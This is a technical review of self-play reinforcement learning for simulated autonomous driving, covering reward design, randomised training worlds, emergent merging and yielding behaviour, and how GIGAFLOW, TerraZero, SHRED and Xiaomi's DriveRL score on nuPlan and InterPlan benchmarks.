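GIGAFLOW uses reward conditioning, which gives each agent its own reward weights as an input alongside its observations of the road. A single network learns to drive under different combinations of weights, so an engineer can change a driver's style after training by changing the input. For example, lowering the red-light weight makes the policy more likely to run red lights.

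Cusumano-Towner and colleagues checked which inputs matter most. They drew 200 random combinations of settings, ran each through scenarios from nuPlan, grouped the resulting paths into clusters, and looked for the single setting that best predicted a path's cluster. Then they fixed that setting and searched for the next. The strongest predictor was the preferred position in the lane, followed by how close the agent has to get to its goal and how strongly it favours the lane centre. An agent that strongly favours the centre, for instance, stays in its lane even when changing lanes would get it further.

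The collision weight is not among the six they list, although they randomise it to get drivers ranging from very aggressive to very conservative. This may be because the method compares paths, and a cautious driver and a reckless one may take the same path when nobody else comes close. The analysis is therefore better evidence of diversity in lane position and comfort than of diversity in how drivers treat one another. The Tartu team also found that reward conditioning produced the intended range of behaviour.

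GIGAFLOW's results depend heavily on settings that people chose. In the test in which its drivers averaged over 3 million km between incidents, every driver had the highest collision, off-road and red-light weights. The team also removed the noise in how vehicles move and the randomised traffic lights, and made vehicles seem 10 cm bigger on each side than they were. These settings are reasonable for producing safe traffic, but the drivers in the training traffic were much worse.

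### Random worlds and bad drivers

Randomising the reward weights is one case of domain randomisation, which means varying the training conditions so that the policy does not depend on any one of them. GIGAFLOW also randomises the length of road users from 0.8 to 7 m, how strongly they respond to throttle and steering, and their top speed. It models pedestrians as very small, agile vehicles. During training, GIGAFLOW hides 40% of the road-edge points and half of the lane points from each agent, partly to mimic imperfect sensors and partly to save memory.

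GIGAFLOW's traffic lights reflect careful design by hand. The simulator randomizes the timing of each light independently, so crossing streams of traffic can have green at the same time. It also removes 20% of individual lights, 20% of whole groups of lights, and all the lights in 20% of episodes. If these removals are independent, about half the lights remain on average. These choices teach the policy to cope with missing or wrong signals, which are common in benchmarks built from recorded sensor data.

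No red light in training lasts longer than 10 s. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they imposed this cap because an agent that maximises discounted reward is impatient. If an agent's goal is just beyond the light, a 10 s wait reduces its discounted reward by about 0.03, so it gains by running the light only if its penalty weight for running a red is below 0.03, which is true of about 3% of agents. A 60 s wait would reduce the reward by 0.18, and about 18% of agents would gain by running the light. With the cap, nearly all agents learn to stop. They also stop at the much longer reds in the benchmarks, because the policy has no memory and an agent can't tell how long it has been waiting.

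The Tartu team attributes part of its shortfall against GIGAFLOW to reward hacking at traffic lights, where its drivers found ways to collect reward that the designers had not intended.

GIGAFLOW also adds hand-written driver errors. Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason and then continue driving, as a distracted person might. These agents get no warning, so their earlier driving does not reveal that an error is coming. GIGAFLOW leaves their experience out of the training data, presumably so that the policy does not learn from actions it did not choose. These short scripted rules determine which human failings the other drivers learn to expect. They do not include, for example, a driver who sees another car but misjudges its speed.

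### Scripted road users in TerraZero

Wu and colleagues think randomisation alone leaves too much out. GIGAFLOW's scenes, they point out, contain no construction zones, crash sites or jaywalkers. TerraZero, which they trained on real road maps, adds these through a set of generators that an engineer can switch on in any combination:

- cars that follow IDM, in a default, assertive or cautious mode that can change within an episode, and cars steered by a hand-written planner
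- parked cars, buses and trucks
- crashed vehicles in four standard arrangements, such as a rear-end chain
- construction zones made of traffic cones, sometimes with a worker standing in them
- pedestrians who use crossings and avoid one another by a fixed rule, and jaywalkers who walk straight across until they reach the far side

IDM cars are thus used in training the drivers meant to improve on IDM. This helps because copies of one policy can settle into symmetrical habits that an IDM car does not share, so the policy has to learn to handle a driver that does not cooperate as it expects. For drivers meant to serve as simulated traffic, Wu and colleagues scripted only some of the vehicles and let the policy control the pedestrians and cyclists.

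TerraZero also checks more traffic rules than GIGAFLOW does. A driver breaks the red-light rule if its path crosses the stop line on red, and the stop-sign rule if it does not stay below a set speed for long enough before crossing. The penalty is 3 plus an amount that grows with speed for a red light, and 5 for a stop sign. Every car faces the same penalties, whereas in GIGAFLOW some agents can run red lights with almost no penalty. TerraZero can also halt or remove the offender. None of its reward terms covers right of way, so a driver who stops properly at a stop sign and then pulls out in front of a car with priority breaks no rule unless they collide.

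Wu and colleagues credit the scripted scenes for TerraZero's score of 70.87 on InterPlan, a benchmark of rare and difficult situations, where the best earlier planner scored 63.66. They may be right, since InterPlan tests construction zones, accident sites and jaywalkers, the same situations they scripted. But TerraZero differs from its rivals in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the scripted scenes contributed. If they are right, drivers do best in the kinds of rare situation that people chose to include.

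Other groups design these parts differently. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), an agent that crashes, leaves the road or runs a red light stops immediately and becomes an obstacle for the others. Each agent's speed limit is the top speed of the recorded human driver it replaces, plus a tolerance. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) uses eight reward terms for motorways alone. The progress term is divided by the agent's speed so that fast drivers do not earn more just for covering more distance.

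### How rewards go wrong

That division by speed looks like a fix for a problem seen in training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) argue that most driving rewards are built from such fixes, with poor results. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and developed eight checks for finding flaws in a reward.

One check is for reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that usually leads to good driving instead of good driving itself. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers. Shaping speeds up learning, but it can conflict with good driving. One of the papers penalised lane changes, which would discourage a driver from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. GIGAFLOW's lane-centre and forward-speed terms are also shaping. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say the speed term makes early training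 faster and helps drivers avoid gridlock.

In another check, Knox and colleagues compared staying parked with driving halfway and then crashing. Any sensible person would prefer staying parked, but the crash scored higher in seven of the nine papers for which they could calculate the totals. For the other two, they calculated how many successful trips make up for one crash and converted the answer into kilometres per collision. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would score higher than staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US.

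GIGAFLOW's reward is not much stricter. Take its most cautious driver, a trip with a single destination, and a crash at 10 m/s, and ignore the small terms and discounting, as Knox and colleagues do. A successful trip is worth 1, staying parked about 0, and a crash −4. The break-even success rate $p$ satisfies

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-4) = 0,$$

so $p = 0.8$. At this rate, driving is worth as much as staying parked even if one trip in five ends in a crash. On 2 km trips that is one crash every 9 km, while US drivers average one police-reported crash every 829,000 km.

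Yet GIGAFLOW's cautious drivers hardly ever crash. The break-even rate compares driving at a fixed level of skill with not driving at all, while a trained driver mostly chooses whether to wait a moment. Waiting two seconds lowers its reward by only 0.007, so even a mild crash penalty makes it wait. The check is therefore a poor guide to how a highly trained policy drives when caution means a short wait. It becomes more relevant in dense traffic, where waits can be long. If waiting for a gap would take a minute, the same cautious agent should accept about a 5% chance of a crash at 5 m/s to avoid the delay. Human drivers would not knowingly take that risk, and dense traffic is where developers most want realistic simulated drivers.

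The third criticism is that designers tune rewards by trial and error. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms until the driving looked right. A reward tuned this way fits the situations the designers watched, and its effects elsewhere are unknown. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, using official figures such as the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2020 as the value of a statistical life. That would justify the weights, but the designer would still have to put a price on a near miss or on a driver forced to brake.

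The papers in the review date from before large-scale self-play, and GIGAFLOW avoids some of their faults. Its developers published the reward formulas, weights and discount factor, whereas only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely specified its problem thoroughly. Randomising the weights also makes the policy less dependent on any single set. But the designers still chose the ranges of the weights and which terms to include. They included no term for right of way, so the policy is not directly rewarded for respecting it.

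### A plain reward plus human driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* argues against tuning rewards at all, and criticises GIGAFLOW for needing nine individually tuned terms. It uses a sparse reward instead: +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. This reward contains no shaping, so it passes the first of the checks above. It is not enough on its own, because an agent could satisfy it while driving backwards, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

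The missing rules come from recorded human driving. During self-play, a second term in the training objective penalises the policy for deviating from an anchor policy fitted to as little as 30 minutes of these recordings. The resulting drivers cause fewer collisions among replayed human traffic than drivers trained on the sparse reward alone. Nobody has to write rules for following distance or yielding, because the recordings contain examples of both.

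By the break-even test, the sparse reward is more permissive than GIGAFLOW's. With +1 for success and −1 for a crash, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked if more than half of trips succeed. The human data therefore has to supply some of the missing caution, as well as driving manners. People still decide how strongly to pull the policy towards the anchor and whose driving to record. The simulated trips also take their starting positions and goals from recorded traffic, so human data shapes the environment too.

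### Which rules disappear and which ones move

Self-play removes the rules for how one driver responds to another. GIGAFLOW has no formula for following distance, no test for a safe lane change and no priority rule for a merge, all of which IDM-based traffic needs. Rules about fixed things, such as lanes, road edges and red lights, become penalties in the reward. Designers script human error into the environment, as inattention or a jaywalker on a fixed path.

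The map also contains rules. Wu and colleagues report that TerraZero's drivers learned to keep left in left-hand traffic without explicit supervision. But the map already specified which side to use, because every lane in it has a direction. The drivers can see that direction, and the reward penalises them for facing the wrong way.

Moving a rule into the reward makes it harder to change precisely. An engineer who wants IDM cars to follow two seconds behind the car ahead instead of 1.5 changes one number and can predict the result. GIGAFLOW has no number for following distance, so the engineer would have to try different collision weights and measure what happens. To simulate a city where drivers give way to traffic from the right, the engineer would have to add a penalty for failing to yield, define who has priority at each kind of junction, and train the drivers again.

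## Joint behaviours that appear without being programmed

GIGAFLOW's reward has no term for right of way or for making room for another car, yet its cars merge, get through junctions without traffic lights and clear jams. These are joint behaviours, which succeed only if several road users adjust to one another. In a zipper merge, for example, two lanes narrow into one and cars from each lane take turns, so one driver has to leave a gap and another has to take it. Stopping at a red light is not a joint behaviour, because it works whatever anyone else does.

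It also matters whether the designers rewarded the behaviour. GIGAFLOW's agents lose reward for crossing on red, so most of them learn to stop, as expected. They get no reward for taking turns at a merge, and will do so only if it gets them to their destinations with fewer crashes. The most convincing case of emergence would be a joint behaviour that no reward term describes. Some behaviours that researchers have called emergent don't meet both conditions, and for others the evidence is a handful of videos.

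### Early experiments

*Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (2020) describes a simulator of merging traffic with realistic road geometry, which at first contained only simple rule-based cars. Drivers trained there by reinforcement learning were then added to the traffic, and training was repeated in the more varied mix. Three such stages greatly raised the rate of successful merges, though some merges still ended in collisions.

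The evidence for negotiation consists of illustrated episodes. In one, a car turns on its indicator, waits until the car beside it in the entrance lane has accelerated, and then merges. In another, a car overtakes to find a gap because a third car is changing lanes at the same time. In a third, a car brakes suddenly for a very aggressive IDM car, so only one of the two drivers gives way. A single episode can't show that the indicator affected the other cars. To test that, the developers would have had to disable the indicator and count how often other cars still made room.

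Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, looked for road rules that nobody had coded, both legal ones, such as stopping at red lights, and informal ones, such as keeping one highway lane for fast traffic. They report that such rules can emerge as the best solutions for maximising traffic flow, and that noisy perception and a high density of agents are crucial. A plausible reason is that drivers who see one another perfectly can avoid collisions at a junction without any rule, and drivers on an almost empty road have little use for one, but drivers who are unsure where the others are will be safer with a rule they can follow without looking closely.

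Traffic flow depends on all the cars, so an objective that maximises it already favours cooperation. Coordinated policy optimisation (CoPO), a method that Zhenghao Peng and colleagues published in 2021, builds cooperation in more openly. Each car trains on a mixture of its own reward and the average reward of the cars near it:

$$r = \cos\phi \cdot r_{\text{own}} + \sin\phi \cdot r_{\text{neighbours}}$$

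At $\phi = 0$ the car is selfish, at 45° it weighs its neighbours' rewards as heavily as its own, and at negative angles it gains from their losses. The algorithm also adjusts $\phi$ to raise the total reward of all the cars, so one would expect it to produce cooperative driving.

### Two bottlenecks in GIGAFLOW

Each GIGAFLOW agent collects only its own reward, so it has a reason to cooperate only if cooperating increases that reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built two scenes to test whether it does, and ran them with versions of the policy saved at different points in training. The same policy drove every car.

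In the blocked-highway test, an accident closes all but one lane. The team ran each version 100 times and recorded which cars got past the accident. The training times in the table assume GIGAFLOW's full speed of 4.4 billion steps an hour.

| Training steps | Training time | What the cars do |
|---|---|---|
| $10^8$ | 80 seconds | leave their lanes and crash |
| $10^9$ | 14 minutes | drive forward, avoid collisions and sometimes change lanes, but only cars on the right get through |
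| $5 \times 10^9$ | 1.1 hours | merge, but cars from the leftmost lane usually fail |
| $10^{10}$ | 2.3 hours | sometimes merge from the leftmost lane, but not reliably |
| $10^{11}$ | 23 hours | all get through, without incident |

The skills appear roughly in order of how much help a driver needs from other drivers. A car on the right only has to keep going, while a car in the leftmost lane has to cross every other lane and needs a driver in each one to leave room.

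Agents most likely leave room because a short delay reduces their reward far less than even a mild crash. The driver in the open lane can't tell whether the car edging towards it is cautious or one of the few that lose little reward by crashing, so slowing down is worthwhile even if a crash is unlikely. The blocked car has an incentive to keep edging forward, because it will never collect the reward for reaching its destination if it stays where it is. Neither agent needs to be rewarded for helping the other. This explanation follows from the reward formulas, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not test it, for instance by making every driver cautious or every driver reckless.

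In the other scene, road closures force three streams of traffic into one, with no traffic lights. Early in training, only the cars turning right succeed. Unprotected left turns and U-turns come later, and all cars succeed reliably only after $10^{12}$ steps, at the end of the full run. The team ran 1,000 trials and displayed the worst 100, so the displayed trials were not selected to hide failures.

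A policy can pass every run in these tests and still fail sometimes. A policy that failed in 3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure. For 1,000 runs, the corresponding failure rate is 0.3%. A perfect result is enough to show that the policy has learned to merge, but far too coarse to measure how often it crashes. The tests also record only whether each car got through, not how long it waited, who let it in, or whether the lanes took turns.

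The distances driven in training give a rougher measure that covers all the traffic. The cars drove 3 million km in the first $10^{10}$ steps, an average of under 4 km/h. They averaged about 12 km/h between $10^{10}$ and $10^{11}$ steps, and about 20 km/h after that. Better merging and better driving on empty roads probably both contributed, but their effects can't be separated using distance alone.

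### Jams and turns in general traffic

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also describe behaviours they saw in ordinary training traffic, outside any set-up test. Cars made zipper merges, squeezed past one another in jams, got through congested roundabouts and uncontrolled junctions, resolved occasional gridlocks, and made multi-point turns to get away from accidents. The paper gives no counts of these behaviours, only observations from watching the simulation. Zipper merges would be simple to count. If cars from two equally long queues merged in random order, consecutive cars would come from different queues about half the time, and in a real zipper merge this would happen much more often.

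Resolving a gridlock takes cooperation from the other cars, so a policy that has learned to do it with copies of itself can still get stuck with a driver that never backs up. When the GIGAFLOW policy drove among CARLA's rule-based cars, gridlocks caused by those cars made up a third of all its infractions. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes one way this happens. The policy pulls out to pass a car while another is coming the other way. The policy and the oncoming car both brake in time, but then neither moves.

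Multi-point turns are emergent in the sense that nobody programmed them, but they are not joint behaviour, because a car can make one on an empty road. They are also closely tied to the reward. Each GIGAFLOW agent has its own penalty for reversing, and agents with a low one turn round in several moves to reach a goal behind them, while others make a U-turn or drive round the block. When the team changed only the vehicle's dimensions, a compact car made a U-turn where a larger vehicle made a three-point turn.

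The team's more careful evidence about interaction comes from pairs of scenes that differ only in one vehicle's behaviour. In one scene a scripted car drives at constant speed, and in the other it does something unexpected. When the scripted car cut in, the policy changed lanes to avoid it, and when it stopped in the road, the policy drove round it. The scripted car must have caused these reactions, since nothing else differed. But the comparison shows only one side of a joint behaviour, because the scripted car did not respond to the policy. The paper also illustrates these reactions with chosen scenes and reports no success rate over a larger number.

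### Who gives way

The Tartu team counted which car yielded in 63 encounters it set up at junctions and roundabouts. In each, one car was on the main road and the other was on a side road behind a give-way line, and they would have collided if both had kept their speed. The team's policy drove both cars with its reward weights at the top of their training ranges, so the cars drove carefully.

There were no collisions, but the car on the main road, which had priority, gave way in 59% of the 63 encounters. In a sample that small, this is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. When the team hid the give-way line from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter. Who went first evidently depended on the cars' positions and speeds, and hardly at all on the line.

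No reward term describes this joint behaviour, and it differs from what traffic law requires. The reward encouraged avoiding a crash, and either order of going through avoids one equally well.

The team's pedestrian tests show the same effect of the reward. In 64 scenes a pedestrian stood waiting at a crosswalk, and the policy stopped in 39% of them. When the team made the pedestrian walk across on a fixed path, the policy stopped in 14% of the scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, and drove across in front in 15%. The team counts both stopping and passing behind as yielding, which gives 85%, although most of those cars never stopped. The car risks a collision penalty if the pedestrian is already on the road, but receives no penalty for driving past one who is waiting.

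In 128 further scenes, a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, and in all but one it changed to the correct lane before turning. This is an individual skill. For left turns, the car changed lanes only one to three seconds beforehand, which would be difficult if the other lane were full.

Records from the end of training show that avoiding collisions is partly a joint skill. Each car's collision weight was drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so about 19% of random pairs include a car with a weight below 0.1, but such cars were involved in 49% of the collisions. The other car's weight made little difference, which suggests that a careful driver has limited ability to prevent a crash with a careless one.

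### Driving on the left

Wu and colleagues present left-hand driving as another emergent behaviour of TerraZero. They trained five policies on different sets of maps and tested each in several cities, including Singapore, where people drive on the left. They used a realism score that measures how closely simulated motion matches recorded motion. In Singapore, a policy trained only on US cities scored 0.747 and one whose training maps included Singapore scored 0.748, each over about 100 scenarios. Wu and colleagues argue that a policy that had memorised driving on the right would have failed there.

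The result shows that the policy follows lanes instead of a fixed side of the road. But the map already specifies each lane's direction, the reward penalises driving against it, and in training the policy's goals always lay further along lanes it could legally follow. A policy that has learned to follow lane direction will drive on the left wherever the lanes for its direction of travel are on the left. In the Singapore realism test, the cars also started from their recorded positions, so they were already on the correct side.

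None of this requires drivers to adjust to one another. Switching to driving on the left is hardest at junctions, where right turns now cross oncoming traffic instead of left turns. A test of joint behaviour would look only at those right turns and measure whether cars still accept sensible gaps, whereas the realism score averages over all kinds of driving. Wu and colleagues also measured safety in Singapore, and the policies scored well, but every other vehicle in that test replayed its recorded path and could not respond.

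GIGAFLOW probably had more practice at this than TerraZero's US-trained policy, because its mirrored training maps turn right-hand towns into left-hand ones.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the policy's behaviour around pedestrians with four selected episodes, including one where a car yields to a jaywalker in Las Vegas, and with further videos on a website. These examples show what the policy can do, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does so.

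### Cyclists and pedestrians that learn too

In most of these experiments the pedestrians follow scripts, so a driver can learn to avoid them but they can't learn to negotiate with each other. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together. Most of the team, from Applied Intuition and the University of California, Berkeley, had also worked on TerraZero, whose simulator they used. As in GIGAFLOW, training uses no human demonstrations, and all three kinds of road user start from random behaviour.

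Where GIGAFLOW moves pedestrians like tiny cars, SHRED gives each kind of road user its own way of moving:

- Vehicles choose among the same 12 combinations of jerk as in GIGAFLOW.
- Pedestrians choose how to change their speed and how fast to turn, up to a jogging pace of 3 m/s, and can also stop dead.
- Cyclists choose an acceleration and a steering angle, with the finest choices near zero, where most cycling happens.

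All kinds of road user share the part of the network that encodes the scene, but each kind has its own parts for storing information about earlier moments, choosing actions and estimating future reward. Rewards for a pedestrian and a truck differ in size, so the training program also rescales the value estimates and advantages separately for each kind. Otherwise the kind with the largest numbers would dominate the updates.

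The rewards also differ by type of road user. Cyclists get a small bonus for riding near the edge of the road. A vehicle's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian. Pedestrians have no lane to follow, but they lose between 0.5 and 2 for each second they spend on the road away from a crosswalk. A pedestrian who jaywalks for five seconds therefore loses at least 2.5, while reaching a destination earns only 1. SHRED's pedestrians are doing what the designers rewarded when they keep to the pavement and use crosswalks. The reward does not specify who goes first when a driver and a pedestrian meet at a crosswalk, so how they settle this would be a better example of emergence, but Chang and colleagues do not count such encounters.

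The study tests whether joint training makes a better driver by comparing the jointly trained policy with a vehicle-only one. The vehicle-only policy trained on the same maps, with the same vehicle rewards and movement, but in traffic with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. Both policies then drove on InterPlan, a benchmark of rare and difficult situations.

| Policy | InterPlan, official 80 scenarios | InterPlan, all 335 scenarios |
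|---|---|---|
| SHRED | 67.50 | 70.14 |
| SHRED, vehicles only | 54.19 | 66.65 |

The gain is 13.3 points on the official scenarios and 3.5 on the full set. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to the official set having a higher concentration of difficult encounters with other road users. If the 80 official scenarios are among the 335 and the scores are simple averages, almost the whole gain comes from those 80, and the two policies would score about 71.0 and 70.6 on the other 255. A gain of 13.3 points over 80 scenarios is equivalent to about eleven scenarios going from zero to a perfect score. The paper reports no repeated training runs for this comparison, so some of the gain could be luck.

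The comparison also changes two things, because the vehicle-only traffic has scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. It therefore can't show whether learned pedestrians matter or whether the policy simply benefits from encountering cyclists in training. SHRED's table also omits TerraZero's planner, which likewise controls only vehicles and trained among scripted pedestrians and hazards. That planner scored 70.87 on the official scenarios and 71.31 on the full set, higher than SHRED on both. Joint training may still be useful, but a planner can evidently do as well on this benchmark without it.

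In a second ablation, Chang and colleagues tested how realism changed when every road user was given the pedestrian's way of moving, the vehicle's rewards, or both. Sharing the movement model lowered the realism score from 0.721 to 0.718, and sharing the rewards lowered it to 0.714. Sharing both lowered it to 0.686, a far larger drop than the other two combined. That version also shared the parts of the network that are normally separate, which may explain some of the drop. Vehicles lost the most realism. These results are good evidence for modelling types of road user separately, but little evidence about whether road users cooperate.

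*SHRED* reports that pedestrians form groups although nothing rewards them for it. The team put between 64 and 1,024 pedestrians into each of 32 scenes for a minute and measured how many spent at least half the time within 5 m of someone moving with them, how closely neighbours' directions matched, and how large the groups were. All three measures rose with the number of pedestrians.

SHRED's baseline was pedestrians frozen in random positions, facing random directions. This is a weak baseline, since people who never move can't walk together. The learned pedestrians get destinations along pavements and across crosswalks, so many of them walk in the same direction along the same narrow strip. Adding more of them puts more companions within 5 m, even if each ignores the rest. A better baseline would be pedestrians who walk to the same destinations without seeing one another. If the learned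 pedestrians formed larger groups than these, they would be adjusting to each other.

Chang and colleagues caution that richer right-of-way conventions and traffic rules may not emerge if the simulator's movement models and rewards don't capture them. The Tartu junctions are an example of this.

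## How learned drivers score against hand-written and imitation-trained ones

The standard planning benchmarks score a vehicle on whether it gets along its route without causing a crash, leaving the road or jolting its passengers. Drivers trained by reinforcement learning now score higher than both hand-written and imitation-trained planners, narrowly in ordinary traffic and by a wide margin in rare situations. The score has no term for right of way, however. At the Tartu team's junctions, the car with priority gave way more than half the time, which would hardly have lowered its score.

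### How a run earns its score

The usual test of ordinary driving is val14, a set of 1,118 recorded nuPlan scenes that cover 14 common types of situation. The planner drives one vehicle for 15 seconds in each. In the reactive mode, IDM controls the other vehicles, while pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements. In the non-reactive mode, everyone repeats the recording. A program then scores the run:

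$$\text{score} = 100 \times m_1 m_2 m_3 m_4 \times \frac{5P + 5T + 4S + 2C}{16}$$

$P$ is the planner's progress along the route as a share of the human driver's. $T$ measures whether it stayed clear of imminent collisions, $S$ how well it kept to the speed limit, and $C$ whether its braking, accelerating and steering were comfortable. The four multipliers penalise serious failures: causing a collision, leaving the road, driving against traffic, and hardly moving. Each multiplier is 1 if the planner avoids the failure and normally 0 if it doesn't, though hitting a traffic cone only halves the score.

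A planner that covers 80% of the human's distance but is otherwise faultless scores 93.75. One that drives perfectly for 14 seconds and then runs into the car ahead scores 0. The benchmark result is the average score over all runs.

InterPlan applies the same scoring to nuPlan scenes edited to include eight kinds of rare situation: construction zones, accident sites, jaywalking pedestrians, squeezing past a stopped vehicle, overtaking with oncoming traffic, and lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic. Every planner drives among reactive cars. The official set has 80 scenarios, and a larger one has 335.

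### Ordinary traffic and rare situations

Wu and colleagues compared TerraZero with published planners, including hand-written and imitation-trained ones. The best-known hand-written planner, PDM-Closed, generates candidate paths at every step, each combining a sideways offset from the lane centre with an IDM setting that controls speed. It simulates the candidates, rates them on progress, time to collision, comfort and lane-keeping, and follows the highest-rated one. The first three criteria also count towards the nuPlan score, so PDM-Closed directly optimises much of what the benchmark measures. SPDM is a variant with a richer set of candidates. Diffusion Planner and FlowDrive learned to generate paths by imitating recorded drivers.

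| Planner | Type | val14, reactive | InterPlan, 80 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | hand-written | 77.33 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | hand-written | 92.13 | 42 |
| SPDM, 15 candidates | hand-written | 92.28 | 42.00 |
| SPDM, 60 candidates | hand-written | 91.60 | 63.66 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 82.73 | 25.8 |
| FlowDrive | imitation | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| FlowDrive, with PDM-Closed's rating rule choosing the path | mixed | 92.96 | 44.05 |
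| GIGAFLOW | self-play | 93.8 | none published |
| TerraZero | self-play | 94.19 | 70.87 |

On val14 the hand-written planners are close behind. TerraZero's lead over PDM-Closed is what it would gain if 23 of the 1,118 runs went from zero to a perfect score, and its lead over GIGAFLOW is worth about four such runs. Differences that small deserve little weight. Wu and colleagues list CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning without self-play, at 90.60. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, lists it at 93.12, possibly for a later version. The gap between the two scores is more than six times TerraZero's lead over GIGAFLOW.

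Val14 contains 4.7 hours of driving in total. TerraZero's collision score of 99.02 implies about eleven runs with an at-fault collision, or one every 25 minutes, a rate that would be unacceptable for a taxi. The benchmark may be responsible for many of these, since Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trace all 15 of GIGAFLOW's collisions on val14 to faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. A planner at this level has little room to improve on val14, and the test is far too short to show how safely it drives.

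Imitation-trained planners score lower when the traffic reacts to them. Diffusion Planner scores about 90 among replayed cars but about 83 among IDM cars, probably because it learned from recordings, in which no car drives like IDM.

InterPlan separates the planners much more clearly. PDM-Closed falls from 92 to 42, and the imitation-trained planners, whose training recordings contain few construction zones, fall further. TerraZero falls only to 70.87. On the 335-scenario set, its weakest component is progress, at 67.1, so it often fails to get far enough along the route. It also causes a collision in at least 4.5% of those runs, compared with about 1% on val14.

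SPDM's number of candidate paths is set by hand, and the better setting differs between benchmarks. With 15 paths it scores 92.28 on val14 and 42.00 on InterPlan, compared with 91.60 and 63.66 with 60 paths. SPDM can only choose a path on its list, and the longer list probably includes more ways around an obstacle. A developer who tuned SPDM on val14 alone would choose 15 paths, gaining 0.68 points there but losing about a third of the InterPlan score.

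The 60-candidate version of SPDM is only 2.6 points behind TerraZero on val14 and beats both imitation-trained planners in the table by more than six points, so it would be sensible to use it everywhere. Wu and colleagues are therefore too harsh in concluding that no single SPDM setting is strong on both benchmarks. TerraZero was tuned too. One trained network produced both of its scores, but Wu and colleagues chose the reward weights and vehicle parameters to feed into it for each benchmark.

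TerraZero also had relevant practice, because its scripted training scenes resemble InterPlan's. Wu and colleagues report only averages over all eight kinds of scene. Separate scores for the lane changes and for overtaking, which no training script specifically covered, would show how far TerraZero's skill extends beyond what it practiced.

The official set is also small. If most runs score near 0 or near 100, an average over 80 of them has a standard error of about five points, and TerraZero leads SPDM by 7.2. The larger set gives a more reliable average. On that set, TerraZero scores 71.31 and Flow Planner, the best imitation-trained planner in the comparison, scores 61.82, but SPDM has no score. The evidence that learned planners beat imitation-trained ones in rare situations therefore looks strong, and they probably also beat the best hand-written ones there.

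### Self-play or just reinforcement learning

DriveRL, the driver in the Xiaomi report, scores 94.25 on val14 in reactive traffic, which is higher than TerraZero's score. It trained as the only learner in its simulated world rather than in self-play. The surrounding cars replayed recordings in half of the training scenes, and IDM controlled them in the other half. Training took about 21 hours on 96 GPUs.

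Searching over possible actions while driving raises this to 94.53. At each step, the search draws up to 64 possible first actions from the policy and simulates each for one second. It scores each action by adding the reward collected during that second to the critic's estimate of later reward, and replaces the policy's preferred action only if another scores higher by a fixed margin.

The Xiaomi team also trained self-play versions, in which the policy controlled up to ten other vehicles. Averaged over three sets of scenarios, each in reactive and non-reactive traffic, the best self-play version scored 93.11 and the version without self-play scored 93.01. Three other self-play versions scored between 92.24 and 92.40. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the self-play runs used a quarter as many simulated worlds and twice as many training rounds. Still, these results provide no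 evidence that self-play helps on nuPlan.

The team blames the benchmark, whose cars follow IDM, so a planner gains nothing from having learned how drivers negotiate. That explanation is plausible, and it limits what we can conclude from the table above. The scores of GIGAFLOW and TerraZero are good evidence that large-scale reinforcement learning in closed loop produces capable drivers, but they don't show that training against copies of themselves is what made those drivers capable. This benchmark may be unable to show that.

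DriveRL scores 89.18 and the hand-written PDM-Closed scores 75.19 in reactive traffic on the hardest of Xiaomi's three scenario sets. That gap overstates the weakness of hand-written planners, because the set's creators picked the scenarios on which PDM-Closed had done worst.

OpenGigaflow, released in December 2026, supports the idea that val14 is nearly saturated. Charraut and colleagues report that its drivers, trained in self-play entirely on CARLA's synthetic maps, match GIGAFLOW, TerraZero and DriveZero on the benchmarks. TerraZero trained on nuPlan's own maps, and DriveRL on nuPlan scenes with mostly scripted or replayed traffic. Drivers trained so differently would be unlikely to score so similarly if val14 could still separate them well.

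The choice of training maps seems to matter little. Wu and colleagues trained five policies on different sets of maps, and the policies' average safety scores ranged only from 0.722, for the one trained on five CARLA towns, to 0.740.

### When the score rewards bad driving

The nuPlan score does not penalize running a red light, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out, and it rewards the progress gained by doing so. CARLA's score penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. To measure the effect of nuPlan's omission, the Xiaomi team used a smaller training set-up to compare a policy that could see the traffic lights with a version that was also penalized for crossing on red. The penalty cut violations from 3.88% to 2.03% of cases, counting only scenes in which the human driver had obeyed the light. It also lowered the driving score in all six test settings,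 by 1.2 to 3.1 points.

A developer who chose between these two versions by score would therefore pick the one that runs nearly twice as many red lights. The DriveRL version that scores 94.25 was trained without the penalty.

### From object lists to cameras

The planners above get an exact list of positions and speeds, but a real car does not, and rendering camera images slows a simulator too much for billions of steps of trial and error. Researchers therefore use distillation, in which they first train a teacher policy on object lists and then train a camera-based student network to reproduce the teacher's driving.

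Xiaomi's student is DriveZero, which takes input from four cameras. For each recorded moment, the teacher receives the exact scene and a goal, then drives for four simulated seconds while all other road users follow the recording. The teacher's path becomes the student's target. The student proposes 64 paths, and training corrects only the one nearest the target, so that different proposals can specialise in different manoeuvres. A separate part of the network learns to choose among them. Training uses no human driver's path.

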